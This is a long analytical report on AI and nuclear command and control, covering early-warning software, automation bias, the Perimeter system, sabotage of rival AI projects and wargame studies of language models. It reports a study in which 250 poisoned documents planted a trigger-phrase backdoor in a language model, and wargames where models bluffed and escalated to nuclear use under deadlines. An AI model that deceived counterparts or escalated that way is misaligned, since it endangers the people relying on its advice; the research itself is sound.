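Governments say little in public about what they can track. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, writes only that AI able to reliably locate submarines could erode confidence in retaliation. Stefanick quotes the head of US Pacific Command, who told Congress in 2018 that an armed Chinese missile submarine would be a capability that "must be countered", but did not say how. The public debate therefore relies on physics and historical cases, and a secret advance in either tracking or hiding could overturn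 its conclusions.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a successful attack. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US policy, see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If AI raised the share of the arsenal an attacker could destroy from 70 to 90 percent, it would cut retaliation by two-thirds, a reduction that supporters of damage limitation would value but many academic strategists would consider unimportant. The defender's reaction depends on which view it thinks its rival holds.

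### What a threatened state might do

A government may respond to a rival's AI long before that AI can find the government's missiles. Some responses would protect its second-strike capability but make an accident or a mistaken launch more likely.

| Response | How it protects the force | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Disperse launchers and drive them faster | Enlarges the area to search | More accidents; may look like preparation for war |
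| Build more warheads and decoys | Gives the attacker more targets | A costly arms race |
| Reduce radio messages | Gives the attacker fewer signals to intercept | Harder to correct a mistaken order |
| Raise alert or launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack arrives | A false alarm can start a war |
| Delegate or automate launch | Killing the leaders does not prevent retaliation | Unauthorised or accidental use |
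| Attack satellites | Opens gaps in surveillance | May look like the start of a nuclear attack |

Building more weapons makes it more likely that some will survive. If the state in the earlier example doubled its force to 200 launchers, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would have a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, down from 37 percent. But the rival may respond by building more weapons and sensors. Pimpale thinks a state that is behind in AI would lose this competition, because each new silo would cost that state more than it would cost the rival to defeat.

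Fear of AI-based attacks on command networks could push real governments towards the predelegation and automatic retaliation that some wargame teams chose. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) expect governments with this fear to want fewer steps between an attack and their response. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) also connects automated retaliation to this fear. The most extreme suggestion in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) is that a weaker state could threaten to damage the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory. Missile defence could not stop this, but a state's threat to destroy itself along with everyone else is hard to believe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

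These responses depend on what a government believes, so exaggerated claims about AI can cause them too. Horowitz (2026) expects that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A state that boasts about tracking its rival's submarines may therefore push that rival towards faster and less careful launch procedures, even if the boast is false.

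### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

A state could also attack the AI project it fears. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI data company Scale AI) propose basing deterrence on this threat. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could come to dominate the others. In their view, rivals would therefore sabotage any attempt to build it, and this prospect would deter states from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

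The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference with a model's training, then escalate to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this kind of deterrence already exists. They want governments to make deterrence more stable by clarifying how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. They also recommend that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists and compete with rivals economically and militarily.

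The proposal rightly recognises that rivals would respond if one state were building something that could disarm them. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Stuxnet showed that governments will secretly sabotage a programme they fear. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways.

A nuclear attack is obvious, but a dangerous AI training run may look much like a commercial one, so a government could miss the dangerous project or attack an ordinary company by mistake. It would also have trouble making a threat of cyber sabotage believable because of the cyber commitment problem: proving that it had secret access to a data centre could let the target remove that access. Bombing is easier to threaten openly, but an attack on the territory of a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war.

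A rough calculation with invented values shows when a state would have reason to attack a rival's AI project that might disarm it. Suppose the state rates the harm from losing its nuclear deterrent at 100 and the harm from a nuclear war at 1,000. Covert sabotage works half the time and carries a 1 percent risk of war, an expected harm of 10, so it is worthwhile if the state thinks the project has more than a 20 percent chance of disarming it. Bombing works 90 percent of the time but carries a 20 percent risk of war, an expected harm of 200, so it is never worthwhile. If the state instead rates the loss of its deterrent at 500, sabotage is worthwhile above a 4 percent chance and bombing above 44 percent. A threat to bomb is therefore believable only from a government that is desperate and fairly sure the project will succeed.

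Timing makes the arrangement less stable than mutual assured destruction. A state with a secure second strike can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its model, and Pimpale notes that it works only if applied early. Once a model exists, its owner can store copies in many places, and even an interrupted training run can usually restart from a saved version. Each side therefore has a reason to act on early and uncertain evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, especially if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. They think carefully designed deterrent measures could still discourage racing, alongside international cooperation.

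The case for sabotage also depends on AI being able to defeat nuclear deterrence, which is disputed. Goldstein and Salib argue that if it cannot, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world", although it may win more proxy wars, in which its rivals would not risk using nuclear weapons. In that case, a state worried about its second strike would do better to spend on decoys, quieter submarines and varied launch software than to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. These measures would also make it harder for a rival's AI to disarm the state if the more alarming forecasts prove right.

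## AI in early warning, advice and launch

A government that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike may plan to launch them on warning, which leaves it only minutes to decide whether an alarm is genuine. AI could make alarms more accurate and give leaders more time to think, or it could make leaders too confident in a false alarm. According to the public record for 2026, AI helps defend American nuclear networks and is included in plans for new warning software. There is no evidence that any nuclear state lets AI decide whether to launch.

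### From sensor to launch order

In the United States, a warning usually begins when infrared satellites detect a rocket's heat, within about a minute of launch. Ground radars can confirm it some minutes later, once the missile has risen above their horizon. US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines their data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, from shortly before Correll took over US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in 2025. STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, judge whether North America is under attack. Advisers then brief the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use. If the president orders a launch, crews check the codes on the order before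 carrying it out.

Correll also told the committee that adding data from "non-traditional" sensors would make warnings more accurate. More sensors give operators more ways to check an alarm. The main argument for using AI is that they also produce more data than people can read in a few minutes.

According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), existing systems detect and track launches semi-automatically but rely on people to interpret the results. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants more ambitious software, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). It would combine video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and issue alerts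 with confidence scores within five seconds, preferably two. The alerts would go to human analysts or feed "automated workflows".

Companies had until 24 September 2026 to submit proposals, so the project is still a plan. It covers space and missile threats in general rather than nuclear attack specifically. But some American sensors serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, so software bought for missile defence could influence a nuclear alarm even if nobody had decided to put AI in NC3.

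| Stage | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking launches | Semi-automated systems in use; AI filters in development | No confirmed use of AI | No confirmed use of AI |
| Combining and assessing data | AI tools planned | No confirmed use of AI | No confirmed use of AI |
| Advising leaders | Commanders want AI for planning and analysis; no confirmed use in nuclear decisions | No confirmed use of AI | No confirmed use of AI |
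| Deciding to launch | AI ruled out by policy | Semi-automatic Perimeter system; no confirmed use of AI | AI ruled out by policy |
| Defending the network | AI being added | No confirmed use of AI | No confirmed use of AI |

Secrecy limits what the table can show, especially for Russia and China. In September 2026, China went beyond its 2024 pledge on launch decisions by saying that AI in general "must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Neither the pledge nor the statement sets a specific rule for sensors or analysis. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear power has delegated launch authority to AI, but it is a second-hand account from a weak source and gives no details of Russia's systems.

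In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continues. STRATCOM's commanders sound more enthusiastic. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) quotes the previous STRATCOM commander, who said in 2024 that AI would improve deterrence but that a human decision had to remain in the loop. His successor, Correll, expects the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI in sensing, planning and command to gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage" (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*). The commanders' statements express ambitions and do not establish that STRATCOM has such systems in service.

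The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' remarks to argue that the military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what to attack to prevent it. No official source has confirmed this for nuclear use. If the claim is true, it would matter more than better missile tracking, because predicting a launch relies on weaker evidence than detecting the heat of a rocket already in flight.

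### How much an alarm proves

An illustrative calculation shows how much the meaning of an alarm depends on the situation. Suppose a detector catches 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks. In peacetime, the chance that an attack is under way at any one check is one in ten million. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

(0.0000001 × 0.999) / (0.0000001 × 0.999 + 0.9999999 × 0.00001) ≈ 1 percent.

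In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, the same alarm from the same detector is almost certainly genuine.

| Situation | Chance of attack at each check | Rate of false alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Peacetime, improved detector | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
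| Crisis, after a hacker interferes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

Operators who do not know about the hacker will keep treating a crisis alarm as 99 percent reliable. In 1,000 checks, they can expect one real attack and about ten false alarms. If they recommended retaliation after every alarm, about ten of their eleven recommendations would be wrong, and a single wrong one could start a war.

A second sensor solves most of this problem if the hacker has not compromised it. If an independent radar, as accurate as the original detector, also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 percent to more than 99.9 percent. But if the hacker controls the software that combines the two sensors' data, and can make both appear to report an attack, the second report adds no evidence that the attack is real.

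A hacker who only raised the error rate would probably reveal the intrusion. With one check a minute, the original detector gives a false alarm about every ten weeks, and the hacked one about every 100 minutes. Operators would soon stop believing it, which might suit an enemy planning a real attack. Someone who wanted to provoke a mistaken launch would instead try to cause a single convincing false alarm during a crisis.

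### What Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, judged it a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that he chose not to report the warning to his superiors, though by his own later account he telephoned them to report a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

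Petrov later said he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing, but he was never certain that he was right.

The detector example shows why his reasoning was good. Relations were very tense in 1983, so suppose the alarm alone made an attack 99 percent likely. Suppose also that only 1 percent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but 90 percent of false alarms would show so few. The small number then lowers the chance of an attack to about 52 percent. Now suppose the radars would detect 95 percent of real attacks within the next ten minutes. If they detect nothing in that time, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

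Petrov therefore contributed knowledge about how a nuclear war would probably start, which the satellite software lacked. Programmers could have written his rule into the software only if they had thought of it beforehand. The rule could also be dangerous if an enemy opened with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. A person can notice more easily than software that a rule does not fit the case.

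Petrov's decision in 1983 is good evidence that a person should be able to reject a machine's warning, but one good decision does not prove that people are reliable. Petrov himself thought that his colleagues, who were used to obeying orders, might have handled the alarm differently. In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a missile warning, which officials took 38 minutes to correct. It is also uncertain how close the world came to war in 1983. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union would not have launched on satellite data alone.

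### How AI could improve warning

Agahi describes two ways AI could reduce false alarms. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and it could detect unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. Past false alarms suggest that both would sometimes help.

Software trained on many images of sunlit clouds might well have recognised the reflections that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm. In June 1980, a failing computer chip made American displays show large and changing numbers of incoming missiles. AI could have detected that error too, but so could a much simpler check that each message had arrived intact. The Norwegian rocket incident of January 1995 is the hardest case for AI. Russian radars correctly detected a large rocket, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments,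 and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Better image recognition would not have helped, though a program that searched diplomatic messages for launch notices might have.

These cases fit Agahi's distinction between detecting a launch and deciding whether it is a threat. AI can learn to recognise missiles from thousands of tests and space launches, but nobody has data on a nuclear attack by one great power on another. Comparison with known missiles also works less well for new weapons. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists several weapons Russia is developing to get round missile defences, including nuclear-powered cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones. The drones produce no rocket plume for satellites to detect.

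The optimistic case covers missed attacks as well as false alarms, because warning that rarely misses an attack makes a surprise first strike less attractive. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, would let AI do a great deal in nuclear forces but insist that a person decide on targets and nuclear use.

The improved detector in the table would be a large technical success. It gives one-tenth as many false alarms, which is valuable because any false alarm could lead to a fatal mistake. But about 91 percent of its peacetime alarms are still false, so officers would still need to doubt them.

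### Trusting the machine too much

People who work with automated systems often accept their output without checking it, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight, some with ordinary gauges alone and others with the gauges and a computer aid. The aid failed to point out some events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of these events, although their gauges showed everything they needed. Students with gauges alone responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events.

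In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the army had trained the crews to trust the system's software. The crews had very little time to decide, as officers would in a nuclear alarm, but nuclear warning procedures, unlike Patriot batteries, are not designed for firing quickly.

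Trust in AI also varies with experience. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Officers therefore need thorough training, since a short introduction to a new tool may be worse than none. No lives were at stake in the survey, and most participants had no military role.

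A good AI filter might increase overreliance, because operators learn to be sceptical from the errors it removes. In 1980, Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported that over 18 months the American warning system had produced about 150 false alarms serious enough to need evaluation. Officers of that time knew from experience that alarms could be wrong. In the worked example, the original detector gives about five false alarms a year and the improved detector about one every two years, so an officer using the improved detector might finish a posting without seeing a false alarm. Realistic exercises with false alarms could replace some of that experience.

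The confidence scores that the Pentagon wants could also mislead. A program may report 99 percent confidence that an object is a missile, but the chance of nuclear war could be lower, because the missile may be a test or a conventional weapon aimed at somebody else. An officer with two minutes to decide may confuse the two probabilities, particularly if the screen shows only one number.

### Corrupted data and forged video

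Schwartz and Horowitz give a Soviet example of the effects of biased data. In the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective information that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. A declassified American review concluded that the program contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer.

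Soviet leaders would have been suspicious even without VRYAN, which was not AI in the modern sense. Such a program is dangerous because it can turn its users' fears into a number that looks like independent evidence. If intelligence officers then report only what seems to support the number, the next calculation will be less accurate.

Agahi warns of a similar problem in the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of relying on AI without properly checking the intelligence. AI helped plan the campaign, but this does not establish that it selected the school as a target. The case still shows that when targeting is fast, an unchecked error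 can lead to an irreversible attack.

An enemy could also corrupt the training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to give a language model a hidden fault that made it produce nonsense when a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number of documents needed barely changed with the size of the model. Military software for recognising missiles is not trained on public web pages, so an attacker would need access to a contractor or to classified data. A successful attack could make a filter discard the attacker's missiles as false tracks, and operators would see nothing wrong until something else detected the missiles.

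Forged video could influence a nuclear decision even if no one tampered with the warning system. In the worked example, an alarm is 1 percent likely to be genuine if leaders think an attack very improbable, and 99 percent likely if they put the chance of attack at one in a thousand. A convincing video of a rival ordering an attack could move them from the first estimate to the second, and a false alarm caused by a technical fault would then seem to confirm the attack.

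Some evidence suggests that forged statements can reach leaders. In December 2016, a website falsely reported that a former Israeli defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video of President Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky denied it almost immediately. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an altered video appeared to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft. It spread widely, and some Indian news outlets repeated it.

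None of these forgeries is known to have changed a nuclear alert level. Leaders have sources that the public lacks, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow carries text over a protected link, so a fake voice or face would be useless there. Forgery is probably more dangerous between states with poor communications and short missile flight times. A leader who has seen many fakes may also dismiss a genuine video in which a rival explains that a launch was an accident.

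### Time to decide

AI can lengthen or shorten deliberation, depending on which step it speeds up and what leaders do with the time saved. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Officers need 6 minutes to detect and assess it and 5 to brief the president, and the forces need 7 to receive the order and launch. That leaves the president 12 minutes to decide. If AI cut detection and assessment to 2 minutes, the president would have 16.

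The extra time is useful. In the reconstruction of Petrov's reasoning, ten more minutes without a radar sighting reduced the estimated chance of an attack from 53 to 5 percent. But AI would not make launch on warning possible against every attack. If a submarine's missile arrived in 12 minutes, there would be no time to decide, because the other steps would take 14 minutes even with AI, compared with 18 without it. The government would have to absorb the attack before responding, or decide in advance what to do.

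Military organisations might also use the minutes saved to act sooner. Correll's belief that AI could bring an existential advantage gives commanders a reason to keep up with their rivals, and a system that issues an alert in two seconds leads people to expect a quick response. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out around a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. A five-second pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall. Pausing is safe for a stock exchange because nothing is destroyed while traders wait. A state with vulnerable missiles may believe that it cannot risk a pause, so making the missiles harder to destroy would probably lengthen deliberation more than faster software would.

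### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union dealt with the shortage of time by preparing to retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Once someone switched it on, its semi-automatic Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. The official could then fire rockets that flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

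Perimeter followed fixed rules, but a person took the last step. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that it was still in service. Claims that Russia has since added AI to it are speculation.

Perimeter's one stabilising feature was that it responded to explosions, whereas launch on warning responds to sensor reports that may be wrong. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it let leaders wait during an ambiguous alarm, because they knew retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed them. This explains how Perimeter could be useful to the Soviet Union even while it was secret.

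Its two conditions are not fully independent, because a single accidental or terrorist explosion in Moscow could meet both at once. The official in the bunker would then have to work out, perhaps alone, that no other state had attacked. If a false report of an explosion and a false loss of contact each had a one in a thousand chance of occurring in a crisis, and occurred independently, both would occur together one time in a million. The possibility of a common cause makes the chance of both conditions being met without an attack higher than such a calculation gives.

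In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a system similar to the Soviet Perimeter. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave a president too little time to respond, and that America may therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Schwartz and Horowitz note that very few scholars support automating nuclear use, and that a system based on machine learning could be harder to understand than Perimeter, which follows fixed rules.

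An automated response is a poor solution for the United States, though the problem Lowther and McGiffin describe is real. US submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington, so retaliation does not have to begin within minutes. To make it more likely that someone survives to give the order, the government can protect more of the people entitled to do so. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States also kept missiles that could broadcast launch orders, but people had to decide to use them. The former officials ChinaTalk interviewed discuss why Russia might need an automated chain when the United States does not. Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles and has long feared an attack on its leadership, so it has a stronger incentive to automate, but the risk of error is no smaller.

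### Automated nuclear threats

A state could also automate its launch system to frighten others. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government might do so if it feared an attack on its leaders, expected AI to cause its rapid conventional defeat, or was already losing a war. Like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, the state would make its threat more credible by giving up its ability to back down. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear state may be irrational, but that would not affect an automated launch unless somebody programmed the system to account for it.

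Some of the wargame teams with vulnerable command systems tried this tactic, and the British survey experiments tested how its targets might react. Respondents first read a version in which President Putin gave NATO only a vague warning, and then read the explicit nuclear threats, in which either Putin or an AI system would decide on a launch. This lets researchers separate the effect of automation from the effect of making any explicit threat.

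The first experiment involved 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought nuclear use was more likely than not, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for a NATO strike fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation made the explicit threat more believable and added about 13 percentage points to the estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake.

The 117 Members of Parliament saw all three versions.

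| Average response of MPs | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to a strike, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the public found the automated threat more credible, but the MPs were also more reluctant to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the attacker, or may have thought a machine would be easier to blame when explaining to voters why they had backed down.

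How much automation adds to the effect depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, most of the increase in opposition came from making the threat explicit, and automation added only 0.18 points. When Schwartz and Horowitz instead counted how many MPs would support a strike, the automated threat reduced support by about 13 percentage points compared with the vague warning and by about 9 points compared with Putin's own explicit threat, which means automation accounted for most of the reduction. The study had only 117 participants and its results were inconsistent, so it gives reason to take the tactic seriously but does not reliably estimate how well it would work.

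The MPs' estimate of accidental use may not have been too pessimistic. If Russia connected the detector from the worked example directly to a nuclear missile and ran it once a minute during a 30-day standoff, the chance of at least one false alarm, and so of an unprovoked nuclear launch, would be about 35 percent. Requiring a second, independent sensor to agree would reduce that chance to far below 1 percent, but only if no fault or hacker affected both sensors.

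Letting foreign experts inspect the sensors and software would be the most convincing proof that such a system was switched on, but it would also show them where to interfere to stop a launch or trigger one.

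## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model can influence a nuclear crisis even if it has no authority to launch weapons. Officers may ask it to summarise intelligence, predict a rival's next move or draft options for the president, and its answers can affect which options the president sees. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. They write that American national security agencies have begun to use such models, including business versions of ChatGPT.

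*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government can keep that promise and still rely on a model's advice, so researchers have put models into simulated crises to see what they choose. In one study, nuclear weapons were used in almost every game. In another, every model chose to use them in less than 2 percent of its answers. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the exercises.

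### The wargames of 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study in 2024. As Elbaum and Panter describe it, each of five models played all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model trained without human feedback, escalated most. In training with human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer.

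Max Lamparth and colleagues published *Human vs. Machine*, a US–China wargame, in the same year. Jensen and colleagues summarise it as showing that models can be more aggressive than national security experts and that the models' answers change with the scenario. It is still the most relevant comparison with experts, but the game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts are slower than models to use nuclear weapons.

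Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera's game with one small model and a peaceful starting situation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to list ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 percent. It also eliminated nuclear actions, though there had been only about six across ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, a careless or aggressive user could probably increase it just as easily.

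### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

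On each turn, a model assessed the situation, then predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and separately chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, consisting of eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, and ten nuclear steps. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Any nuclear step carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that moved the action up by one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

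The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games at or above "limited nuclear use" (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games at or above "strategic nuclear threat" (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14%, by accident |
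| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use, a strike with a tactical weapon on a military target. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

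The 95 percent figure may be slightly too high because it appears to count every action scored 450 or more, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats against cities and don't involve firing a weapon. Claude chose the threat at 850 more often than any other extreme move, and in one game described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

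Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear use in 17 percent of its games and lost to every other model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won three-quarters of its games against the others. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

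Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. This is a serious problem because some of the deadline scenarios also encouraged nuclear attack. In one, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne replies that each model behaved in a recognisable way across scenarios. The mineral contest is better evidence of a deadline effect, because its description never mentions nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 used them in both games it played there. But that scenario also had a winner-takes-all rule, so either the rule or the deadline could have caused the change.

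No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a concession lost territory and gained nothing, while a side that launched an all-out nuclear attack could still win. Real leaders give ground in a nuclear crisis because they would rather lose a province than a capital city, and the scoring did not account for that preference. This omission also helps explain why opponents backed down in response to only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

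### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, asked models for advice on single decisions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation in a crisis, and 25 each on arms control, action against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues varied the countries and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

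In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model must recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There is no correct answer, so the benchmark measures how often each model picks each option and whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

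| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
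| Qwen3 | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

All eight models avoided the two nuclear options to some extent, choosing one of them less often than the 40 percent expected from random choice. Gemini recommended both restraint and nuclear use more often than any other model, so a single ranking from cautious to aggressive would be misleading.

The models' advice depended heavily on which country received it. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and some, such as Pakistan, threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Claude never recommended nuclear use in a crisis, but it advised against cooperating on arms control in 54 percent of answers. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time.

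### Why GPT-5.2 looks both safe and dangerous

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers as an adviser in the benchmark, but when it played a leader in Payne's deadline games, it reached the level of nuclear use or higher every time.

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. The average tournament game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices. If the choices were independent and each carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, about 45 percent of games would include nuclear use. At GPT-5.2's own benchmark rate, fewer than 1 percent would, so repetition cannot explain the model's behaviour under deadlines.

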